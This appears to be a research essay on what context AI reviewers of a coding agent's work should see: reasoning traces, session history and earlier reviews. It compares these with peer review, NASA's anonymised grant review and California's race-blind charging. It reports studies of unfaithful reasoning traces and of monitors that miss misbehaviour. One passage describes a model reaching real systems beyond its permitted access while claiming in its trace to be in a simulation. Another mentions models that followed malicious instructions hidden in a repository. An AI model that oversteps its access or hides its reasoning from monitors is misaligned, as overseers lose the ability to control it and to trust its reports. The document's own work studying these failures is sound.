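The explanations in these experiments were often unlike a coding agent's message; some, for example, listed the features behind a prediction. Still, the results suggest an explanation that makes an answer easier to check should help more than one that only makes it sound reasonable.

### What AI judges do with reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions and got 23% right. The table restates the published figures for five of the judges as shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

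| Judge | Wrong answers approved, answer only | Wrong answers approved, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the proposer's reasoning made the two weaker judges, Qwen and Llama, more likely to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek and Claude caught many more wrong answers when they saw it, but also rejected more right ones. Tu and colleagues point out that bad reasoning can still end in a correct answer, so a judge that rejects an answer because of a mistake in the reasoning will sometimes be wrong.

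Claude's verdicts were correct 84% of the time when it saw the proposer's reasoning and 76% of the time when it didn't. That improvement depended on how many of the answers were wrong. If Claude's error rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same but more than about 38% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning would make its verdicts less accurate overall. Most changes from a good coding agent are probably sound, so a reviewer with similar error rates could reject a lot of good work if it saw the agent's reasoning.

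However, the error rates differ from one task to another. On a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of which Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, Claude rejected slightly fewer right answers when it saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's own accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% with the reasoning, but the model approved 99% of the answers. These included 26 of the 30 wrong ones, compared with 12 when it judged without the reasoning.

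The presentation of the reasoning also affected the judges' decisions. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were the same. When the facts came at the end, it fell only to 39%.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, approved more wrong answers after reading the reasoning, probably because its mistakes were harder to see. This matters for the shop, where a capable agent writes the code. But these judges are now old, and the researchers had them give a verdict without first reasoning about the question. A current reviewer that works through the problem may be harder to sway.

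### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace might seem more trustworthy than a rationale, because the model produces it while working and not to persuade a reviewer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. To test faithfulness, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it.

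Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the trace acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In earlier research that Young cites, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on how the traces are classified, and three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

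The traces still revealed much more than the answers did. In Young's keyword analysis, about 88% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 29% of answer texts. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reported a similar gap in small models that run text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only actions and answers detected much less than monitors that also saw the reasoning. In several examples, the model stated in its trace that a cue in the prompt had affected its answer, but left this out of its final explanation. A reviewer who reads only the final explanation could therefore miss the cue's influence.

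*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model may have used the hint without putting that part of its reasoning into words. This is a fair defence of the trace, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because the reviewer still can't conclude that a reason missing from the trace played no part.

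It is also hard to tell which parts of a trace mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model at each step of its reasoning and having it finish the problem 50 times. The importance of a step is then

importance = P(same final answer after the step) − P(same final answer before the step).

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences looked almost equally important. AI judges asked to pick out the steps that mattered did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. Special training helped a good deal when the model's final answer was wrong and much less when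 it was right.

Du and colleagues mainly studied small models solving mathematics problems, but their example is a warning to anyone reviewing a coding agent's work. An agent can fill its trace with phrases like "let me double-check" without the checks affecting the code.

Traces from some of the newest models may be even less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is more challenging to monitor than its past models but still describes its reasoning as legible and informative.

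Davies and Bearman want developers to report how well monitors perform when they see only actions, only reasoning, or both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish such comparisons, and Anthropic publishes results with and without the reasoning for one of its evaluations. The companies use different tasks and measures, so their figures aren't comparable. These results also measure whether a monitor catches misbehaviour, which is a different task from judging whether code works. The trace may be worth scanning for signs of misconduct even if the code reviewer does better without it.

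One case shows how a trace can mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its trace that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads traces and found that it would have missed this incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

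Anthropic also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the same model. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Since they were no more capable than the original, the difference must come from what they hadn't seen. But they lacked the whole preceding record, not only the reasoning, so the test can't show how much the reasoning contributed. Anthropic says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

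### One code change reviewed in four ways

Suppose the online shop sometimes charges customers twice because its system resends the payment request when a connection drops. A coding agent is asked to stop the double charges. The payment provider treats two requests with the same reference number as a single payment, so the agent writes a change that builds the reference from the customer's account number and the amount. A repeated request now has the same reference, and the provider charges the customer once.

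The change has a serious defect. If a customer places two separate orders for the same amount, both get the same reference, and the shop sends the second order without charging for it. The change also waits 60 seconds before repeating a request, which is odd but correct, because the provider refuses repeats within a minute. That rule wasn't in the task statement.

One option is to **show the reviewer only the purpose of the change**. The reviewer gets the task statement, the code and the repository, and can run tests. It sees no argument for approval that could sway it, and may well ask when two payments would share a reference. But it may also reject the change because a 60-second wait looks like a mistake, which the engineer can prevent by adding the provider's rule to the task statement. This option takes little effort and suits work that a reviewer can test. It suits a web agent less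 well, because the agent's actions may be hard to interpret without its reasoning.

**Turn the claims into a checklist.** The engineer, or another agent, takes the author's message and reduces it to statements that the reviewer can check:

- All the tests pass.
- One of the tests covers a customer who orders twice.
- The provider requires a wait of 60 seconds.

The reviewer confirms the first claim by running the tests and the third by reading the provider's documentation. The test log shows that the two orders in the second claim had different prices. The reviewer reruns the test with equal prices and finds the missing charge.

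A checklist keeps the useful facts in a rationale and removes most of the persuasion. It also gives the reviewer a reason to consult the logs, which it might not do after reading a confident summary. But the checklist covers only what the author thought to claim. If the author had never mentioned customers who order twice, the reviewer could have confirmed every item and still approved the defect. So the reviewer also needs an instruction to look for risks that no claim covers. It should mark a claim as unverified if it can't find evidence either way.

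**The reviewer can solve the problem first.** Given the task and the repository but not the change, it writes a short plan to give each order its own reference and reuse that reference if the system has to repeat the request. It then opens the change, sees that the author used the amount instead, and asks when the two methods would give different results. This leads it to the case of two orders with the same price.

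A reviewer that solves the problem first forms its own view before anyone else's solution can influence it, much as a fingerprint examiner analyses a smudged print before seeing the suspect's. Anthropic's test with separate copies gives this approach some support, but none of the experiments above compared reviewers that solved the problem first with reviewers that didn't. The engineer can also use the attempt to judge the reviewer, since a reviewer's approval of somebody else's plan may mean little if it can't produce a workable one itself.

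Solving the problem first takes more work, but for a large change the reviewer can sketch an approach and list likely pitfalls instead of writing all the code. A reviewer from the same model family may make the same mistake as the author and take the agreement as confirmation. It may also reject a good solution because it differs from its own. The engineer can reduce that risk by asking the reviewer for a case where the author's code would behave wrongly, not just a description of how the two approaches differ.

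If the reviewer sees the reasoning in full, it reads the author's explanation for the 60-second wait and doesn't object to it. The author also argues in the message that a repeated request can never cause a second charge, because the account number and the amount identify each payment. Repeated requests do not in fact cause second charges, but the account number and the amount are not enough to identify each payment. A reviewer that concentrates on double charges will find none and may approve the change.

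The reasoning trace could help the reviewer or mislead them. If the agent wrote that two orders might cost the same, but decided this was rare and moved on, a reviewer who read that line would find the defect almost immediately. If the agent never wrote such a line, hundreds of steps of sensible-looking work could make the change seem safer than it is.

A separate agent could read the trace and pass on only questions to test, such as "What happens if two orders cost the same?" The reviewer would then know what to check without seeing the author's view that the problem was too rare to matter. This wouldn't catch anything the trace omits, and the trace could mislead the agent too. If that happened, the reviewer would miss one useful question but wouldn't see an argument for approval.

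For this change, it is probably best to show the reviewer the purpose, including the provider's rule, and a checklist, because tests and logs can settle the important claims. Since this is payment code, it may also be worth the extra work of having the reviewer solve the problem first. Review is harder when the work leaves less evidence. If an agent recommends a new database because it will be easier to maintain in five years, no log can confirm that, so the reviewer needs to read the agent's argument, preferably after writing down its own recommendation.

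## Showing the reviewer earlier drafts, sessions and reviews

Before a code change reaches the reviewing agent at the online shop, its author may have discussed it with an engineer and abandoned a draft or two, and another reviewer may have rejected an earlier version. The engineer could show the reviewing agent all of this history or none of it. The easiest option is to ask the agent that wrote the change to review it in the same conversation, so the reviewer sees the whole working session.

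### Reviewing in the conversation that produced the work

When a model reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote the code, its earlier choices are still in its context, and finding a serious mistake would contradict them. Training may make models more likely to stay consistent with those choices. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words that can signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" and "However", in training examples. The median example in ordinary training sets contained none.

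Tsui then planted the same error in two different places. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 makes. In one version, the user's message gives the wrong answer, 3, and the model replies to it. In the other, the 3 appears in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

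On average, 14 open models corrected errors in their own replies 64.5% less often than the same errors in users' messages. This relative drop is called the blind spot, so a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the knowledge to correct the errors but weren't using it.

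None of the 14 was a reasoning model. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none. The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui presented real mistakes by models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Moving a review to a new session may therefore leave most of a model's real mistakes undetected.

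*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests closer to the shop's situation. In one, models wrote fixes for bugs in real software projects and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. They gave the rating in the same response, in the next turn, or in a new conversation that showed the fix without naming its author.

When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, 99% of the time it rated a fix that passed the project's tests higher than one that failed. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the turn after writing the fix and to 89% when it gave it in the same response, mainly because it rated its failed fixes too highly. In another test, models had written insecure code after following malicious instructions hidden in the repository. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve that code when they reviewed it in the same conversation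 where they wrote it.

The bias was strongest when a model judged work that it had just produced. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's fixes equally well in every format, even when the researchers inserted them into the conversation as if Claude had written them. An engineer who tests a reviewer only on a fixed set of code that the reviewer didn't write could therefore miss this bias. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its score by less than half a point out of 10. The filenames in Popov's experiment had a similarly small effect. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

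These models are no longer current and the conversations were short, so the size of the bias in a day-long coding session is unknown. But this is still good evidence for moving approval decisions to a new session, which also takes little compute because it processes only the work and not the conversation that led to it.

However, a new session may not be enough. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that models tended to accept their own flawed proofs when checking them in the session where they wrote them. When the developers moved the checking to a separate call, the same model still often missed subtle flaws. These observations come from the developers' experience, not a controlled comparison.

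### The Cross-Context Review experiment

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers that saw different amounts of the history. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays. The same model reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews.

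Song scored the reviews with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewer found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything that looks slightly odd or by reporting only the one error it is sure of.

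| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact only, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Full conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Artefact and original prompt, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Full conversation, second review after seeing the first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and a single review in the same session scored 25.7%. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher, at 28.6% to the fresh session's 25.0%.

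Song later audited the records and excluded the third run of single same-session reviews, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, and Song could not confirm that the model had produced them. With that run excluded and the others averaged, only the advantage over repeated review remains statistically significant. The remaining records are also unverified, since they don't include the model's raw output, and Song is the paper's only author.

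The scoring has problems too. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, so a reviewer could get credit for flagging the right line for the wrong reason. If a reviewer found a real defect that nobody had planted, the program counted it as a false alarm. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, while the reviewers in fresh sessions wrote in English, so it may have missed some of their successes.

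Even the surviving result is hard to attribute to the fresh session, because the repeated reviewer had the conversation in front of it and was also reviewing for a second time. A second review can make results worse by itself. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same artefacts and held every review in a separate session. One round had an F1 of 37.6%, and adding a second reduced it to between 26.3% and 30.3%. These figures are higher than those in the table because Song had changed the matching program. The second round found about 0.4 more planted errors per artefact but added at least three false alarms. When asked for new errors after the obvious ones had been found, the model seems to have reported doubtful ones.

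Song penalized the reviewer for reporting the same error more than once, which makes the second round look worse than it was. The published averages imply that even without that penalty, the second round lowered F1 from about 41% to 35–37%.

The experiment leaves open whether a fresh session finds more errors than a single review in the original conversation, and in the table the fresh session found slightly fewer. That seems to conflict with the clear effect that Khullar and colleagues found, but they asked models to rate or approve their own work, which a model can do by agreeing with what it has already said. Song asked for a list of errors, which is harder to answer with simple agreement. The planted errors also came from separate sessions, so they weren't products of the reviewing model's own earlier reasoning.

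It is also unclear whether showing the reviewer the original prompt does harm. Adding the prompt to a fresh session lowered F1 from 28.6% to 23.8%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, it would be a reason to withhold the prompt. But many of the planted errors, such as the miscounted Saturdays, were visible without it. The test therefore provides little evidence about code that runs perfectly but does the wrong job, which a reviewer can detect only if told what the job was.

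*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused these records and added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. It isn't an independent replication, but it suggests that a second review is more useful when it comes from a different model. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Claude also found much the same errors in a fresh session as in the original one, while GPT-5.4 found a somewhat different set.

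### What the reviewer loses with the session

A session log can contain facts that a reviewer needs. Suppose the shop's agent first tried to prevent double charges by storing the order's reference number in a browser cookie. It found that the shop's mobile app deletes cookies, so it dropped that draft and stored the number in the database. A reviewer who hasn't seen the log might call the database unnecessarily complicated and recommend the cookie.

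The reviewer needs to know that the mobile app deletes cookies, but doesn't need to see the hours of work around that fact. The author can add it to the checklist of claims described earlier, and the reviewer can test it. The abandoned draft is rarely useful. If the author has revised a draft after criticism, a comparison of the two versions helps the reviewer confirm the correction. The comparison doesn't show defects that both versions share, so the reviewer should also have the complete current change.

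### Telling reviewers about an earlier rejection

An earlier review differs from earlier drafts and sessions because it comes from somebody whose job was to judge the work. In the Mayfield case, the examiners who verified the fingerprint match knew what the first examiner had concluded. Scientific reviewers can also know that another conference has already rejected a resubmitted paper.

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested this with 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior PhD students at leading American universities. The students thought they were only competing to become reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. A random half of them read in a short checklist on the first page that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper.

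The students who read this gave scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than the other students did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30), and were just as confident in them. The difference was clearest for technical quality and was not significant for originality. A difference of this size can determine whether a selective conference accepts a paper, but experienced reviewers might react differently.

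It might be reasonable to think less of a rejected paper, since a rejection is some evidence of a flaw, but the strength of that evidence depends on facts the reviewer usually lacks. In the earlier example with models A and B, one blind check rejects 63 of A's 1,000 changes, 49 of which are good. It also rejects 180 of B's changes, 40 of which are good. Most of B's rejected changes are therefore bad, but a reviewer who assumed the same of A's would usually be wrong.

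Seeing other people's scores can also sway experienced reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw random scores presented as those of other reviewers. Forty-seven percent of the faculty changed their score, and all but one of those who did moved it towards the scores they were shown. But grant panels generally expect their members to reach a consensus, so some may have changed their scores to cooperate, without changing their minds about the application.

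The order in which reviewers speak seems to matter less. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, studied 1,544 papers at ICML 2020 on which the reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and the least favourable one to join later. For the other half, they reversed the order. Not everyone complied, but the most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second.

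If the first speaker had swayed the others, the conference would have accepted more papers from the first group, whose discussions opened favourably. It accepted 21% of them and 25% of the second group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so a favourable opening probably didn't help papers much. Scores moved towards the average of the initial reviews whoever spoke first.

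All of these reviewers had written their own reviews before the discussion began, which may be why the first speaker had so little influence. The trial didn't test this explanation, because it had no group that talked before writing. People who choose to speak first may also be more persuasive than people who are asked to.

### AI judges that see an earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight AI models for the same kind of influence. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

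Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Two of the Llama models hardly changed. The effect averaged about 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, stories and factual answers. The small effect on code review is somewhat reassuring for the shop, but there were only five code review tasks and the models are old.

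The experiment used only low earlier scores, so it can't show whether a high score would have raised the verdicts. It also doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number. In one case where GPT-4.1 judged a story, its verdict fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, not to the score itself.

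Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages afresh, and 23.0% when the prompt described them only as revisions. When the prompt included the older model's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 11.3%, about half as many as when it judged the messages afresh.

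Leaving out the earlier score is safer than warning the model to disregard it, because warnings had mixed results. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier judgements stopped wrong labels from lowering its accuracy on the marketing messages. A similar instruction failed on a summarising task, where the earlier score still lowered the verdict by almost half a point. Asking the model to analyse each criterion separately made the effect larger.

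### The case for showing earlier reviews

Some of what earlier reviewers wrote is still worth passing on. A reviewer who has seen the earlier criticism can check whether the author dealt with it. Without it, the reviewer may miss a known defect or spend an hour finding it again.

Disclosure also makes it harder to resubmit work until a lenient panel approves it. Suppose, as before, that one blind check lets through 30% of bad changes. If the checks' errors are independent, an agent that keeps resubmitting the same bad change has a 66% chance of approval within three attempts and 83% within five. Each attempt may take an agent only minutes, compared with months for a researcher.

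The shop can prevent this without telling the reviewer about the earlier attempts. It can refuse any change that is identical to a rejected one and hold back any change with an unanswered objection. It can also keep a log of attempts, so the person who runs the system knows how often the author has tried.

Stelmakh and colleagues, in their paper on resubmissions, describe how conferences have differed in who sees a paper's earlier reviews and when. In 2020, the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI required authors to put their earlier reviews at the front of the submission, where every reviewer would read them before the paper. In 2017, the statistics conference AISTATS shared reviews from some earlier conferences only with senior committee members, after initial reviewing. In a survey of medical journal editors, 45% wanted authors to declare earlier rejections and 24% were against it.

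The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, has a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Authors send a paper to a shared pool of reviewers and may revise and resubmit it before they commit it to a particular conference. LMU Munich's *The Future of Reviewing in the ACL Community* links the service's creation to a growing number of submissions and slightly altered resubmissions, which had overloaded reviewers.

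In ACL's original proposal, a revised paper would usually return to the same editor and reviewers, and the authors could attach the earlier reviews with their response. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Area Chair Guidelines*, the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, follows a link to the previous submission and checks that the same reviewers have the new version, unless the authors have asked for different ones. In 2025, reviewers of a resubmission had to say whether the authors had dealt with the earlier weaknesses, and the guidelines discouraged them from raising new ones.

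These arrangements can change. After a software bug exposed reviewers' identities in November 2025, ACL Rolling Review decided to assign new reviewers to the affected resubmissions for the next few cycles. It also planned to update its author guidelines after August 2026.

Returning a revision to the same reviewers helps because they know what they meant by an objection and whether the revision meets it, but they may also defend their earlier opinion. The rule against new objections protects authors from endless demands, which is fair to a researcher with a deadline. It would be a bad rule for payment code, where a defect noticed late can cost customers as much as one noticed early.

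### Passing on the objections without the scores

The shop can keep most of the benefit of earlier reviews by passing on the objections and leaving out the verdict. Suppose the first reviewer gave the double-charge fix 3 out of 10 and called it careless. The review also said that two orders for the same amount would share a reference number, and that a 60-second wait was far too long. After the author has revised the code, the engineer could give the next reviewer two questions:

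- Do two orders for the same amount get different reference numbers?
- Does the payment provider require a wait of 60 seconds?

The new reviewer doesn't see the score, the word "careless" or the first reviewer's name. Turning the objections into questions also helps when the first reviewer was wrong, as with the wait. The new reviewer can answer a question about the wait by looking up the provider's rule, but if it reads the original objection word for word, it might repeat the mistake and reject good code.

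None of the experiments above tested objections without scores. The closest evidence comes from Song's test of second rounds, in which reviewers who saw the earlier questions and the author's answers had an F1 of 30.3%, compared with 26.3% for reviewers who started again with nothing. But Song also noticed reviewers criticising the answers instead of the artefact. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to concentrate on the artefact helped only a little, so a short list of questions about the code is probably better than a transcript of the earlier exchange.

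A long list of earlier objections may lower the reviewer's opinion of the work, much as a low score would, and even a short list can draw attention away from the rest of the code. For important changes, the engineer could use two agents. One receives the list and checks only whether the author has dealt with each item. The other reviews the complete change without seeing the list.

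## Judging in two stages, with the hidden information shown second

In two-stage review, an evaluator records a verdict without the hidden information and then reconsiders it with that information, as fingerprint examiners do under Linear Sequential Unmasking. The method suits information that is both useful and biasing, such as an author's explanation of a code change. The process's designer has to decide how much evaluators may change their verdicts at the second stage. NASA and the state of California both run large two-stage systems and have made opposite choices.

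### NASA's dual-anonymous review

NASA funds outside research through ROSES, a yearly call for proposals that covers many programmes. NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* describes how the agency began hiding proposers' identities from reviewers in nine of these programmes in 2020, about 10% of the total. The share reached 44% in 2024, and NASA made the method its default in 2025.

Each team submits two documents. The first contains the science, the work plan and a budget, all without names. The second names the team and describes its expertise, equipment and other funding. NASA's *Guidelines for Proposers to ROSES Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Programs* tell teams to leave the departure city out of the travel budget and to avoid general boasts such as "more than 50 combined years of experience".

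Teams can still mention an advantage that the project depends on. For example, they may write in the first document that they have time on a particular telescope, without saying who obtained it, and prove it with a letter in the second. Reviewers can then take the telescope time into account before they know who is on the team.

The panel rates every proposal on the first document alone. A NASA employee known as a leveler sits in on the discussion and interrupts if anyone speculates about the team. If that doesn't work, the leveler can stop the discussion of that proposal. Reviewers who think they recognise a team must tell only the NASA programme officer. Under NASA's *Standards for Dual-Anonymous Peer Review* (2023), the officer never confirms a guess. If the guess is right and the reviewer has a conflict of interest, the officer takes the reviewer off the proposal, and the reviewer can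 presumably infer that the guess was right.

Once all the ratings are final, the panel receives the second document, but only for proposals that have a realistic chance of funding. It puts each team in one of three categories:

- Uniquely qualified: the team is exceptionally capable, and it alone has expertise or resources that the project critically depends on.
- Qualified: the team has the expertise, time and equipment to do the work. NASA expects the vast majority of teams to fall here.
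- Not qualified: the team has severe deficiencies in expertise or resources.

The panel must justify the first and last of these in writing. It may not change its rating of the proposal, whatever it learns about the team. The programme officer can still recommend against funding an unqualified team, so the second stage can block a project without changing the rating of its science.

NASA keeps the remaining documents closed because rejected teams often try again. If reviewers had learned who wrote a weak proposal, they would recognise the improved version the following year.

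For most programmes, NASA treats a very good proposal as strong evidence that the team can do the work. That assumption is less safe when the team has to build hardware for a suborbital flight, which takes specialised facilities and a supportive institution. With a senior official's approval, programmes of this kind can use a stricter second stage, in which the panel writes detailed findings and grades the team as exceeding, meeting or not meeting expectations. The people who choose the projects must decide before the review starts how much this grade will count, so that nobody can give experience more weight after seeing which teams have it.

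These rules still applied in 2026, although NASA seems not to have issued a 2026 call. In January, it announced that the 2025 call would stay open until the new one came out (*ROSES-2026 to be Released July 2026*, 2026). It was still adding programmes to the 2025 call in November (NASA, *Amendment 83*, 2026), and it plans to release the next call, ROSES-27, by January 2027 (NASA, 2026). A programme that NASA added in April uses dual-anonymous review, according to the grants website Granted AI. In July, *NASA ROSES-25 Amendment 60* (2026) updated the format of the separate document on expertise for another programme.

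### What changed at NASA

NASA compared success rates before and after the change in three programmes, two in astrophysics and one on planets outside the solar system. The comparison covers about 4,500 proposals from before the change and about 1,000 from after it. Success rates hardly changed for research universities or for non-academic institutions such as NASA's own centres. The average rate more than doubled for other academic institutions, which include small universities and community colleges.

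NASA considers this change too large to be explained by small numbers. But blinding may not have caused it, because budgets and competition also vary from year to year. Small colleges may have sent in better proposals once they heard that reviewers wouldn't see their names. That would be a benefit of the policy, but it wouldn't show that reviewers had been biased. NASA also changed how teams write proposals, how panels discuss them and when reviewers see the team's record, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. The experiment at the Cosyne conference avoided most of these problems by having both kinds of reviewer score the same submissions in the same year.

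NASA also takes the steady success rates at large institutions as a sign that the policy had few unintended consequences, but those rates would have been steady anyway. Suppose small institutions submit 50 of 1,000 proposals, and NASA funds 200 in total. If the small institutions' awards rise from 5 to 10, their success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while everyone else's falls only from 20.5% to 20%.

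Of about 830 reviewers who answered a questionnaire between 2020 and 2024, 80% agreed that the system had improved the quality of the review, and 84% wanted their programme to keep it. The survey also found that 89% thought the discussion had focused on the science and not on the team. This is the most informative answer, because reviewers heard the discussion but couldn't know whether their panel had picked better projects. To judge the second stage, it would help to know how many highly rated proposals came from teams that turned out to be unqualified. If almost none did, the second stage adds little, at least in ordinary programmes.

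### Race-blind charging in California

Since January 2025, California law has required prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a suspect to make a first decision without information that directly identifies the race of the suspect, the victim or the witnesses. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026), a proposed ruling on who should pay for this, describes the procedure in detail.

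The prosecutor reads a redacted police report and decides only whether the case should lead to any charge. Whatever the answer, the same prosecutor then reviews the complete file and makes the ordinary decision, including which crimes to charge. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record the change and explain it. Members of the public can request the explanation after sentencing or after the prosecutor or court dismisses all the charges, with some legal exceptions.

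Prosecutors' offices may leave certain cases out of the blind stage, including homicides, hate crimes, sex crimes and fights caught on video. Many of these depend on forensic evidence or on whether a witness is believable, and in a hate crime the suspect's attitude to race is part of the case. If an office can't put some other case through the blind stage, it has to record why. Counties also collect data on how often the two decisions differ and on the race of the suspects in those cases.

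### How the redaction works

The state's guidelines require offices to remove people's names, descriptions of skin colour, and any statement of race or ethnicity from the narrative part of the police report. Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, reports that 34 of the state's 58 counties remove more than this, using free software from the Computational Policy Lab, a research group at Harvard. One AI model extracts the text from the documents, including handwriting. A language model then removes names, physical descriptions and locations, including neighbourhoods and business names, because a location can be a good clue to race. The process takes one or two minutes.

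The software can't redact photographs or videos, so prosecutors have to save these for the second stage, or exclude the case if they can't make a sensible first decision without them.

The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* reports that the redaction hides race-related information "close to the theoretical limit". The limit exists because prosecutors need the facts of a case, and those facts can be correlated with race. The claim seems to refer to the algorithm the lab piloted in San Francisco and Yolo County. The lab has since switched to language models, which need their own check. One option is to have a model guess the suspect's race from the redacted reports and see whether it does better than it could from the alleged offence alone.

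### Whether blind charging makes a difference

Yolo County, which has used the system since 2021, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. This is reassuring about Yolo's prosecutors, but it doesn't show that redaction helped, because they may not have been biased before it was introduced.

A randomised trial should provide better evidence. It compares cases that go through both stages with cases that get only the ordinary review. The researchers planned to include about 49,000 cases from five sites. They calculated that they would have about an 81% chance of detecting an effect if prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic suspects 2.75 percentage points more often than others and blind charging removes nine-tenths of that gap. A finding of no effect would therefore not rule out a modest benefit.

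The trial had no findings as of July 2025. Alex Chohlas-Wood, who co-directs the lab, told Poggio that results might come out the following year and might show no benefit. The researchers also want to know whether the blind stage changes charging rates for everyone. Prosecutors might feel less sympathy for a suspect without a name, or might choose whichever initial decision they are less likely to have to reverse.

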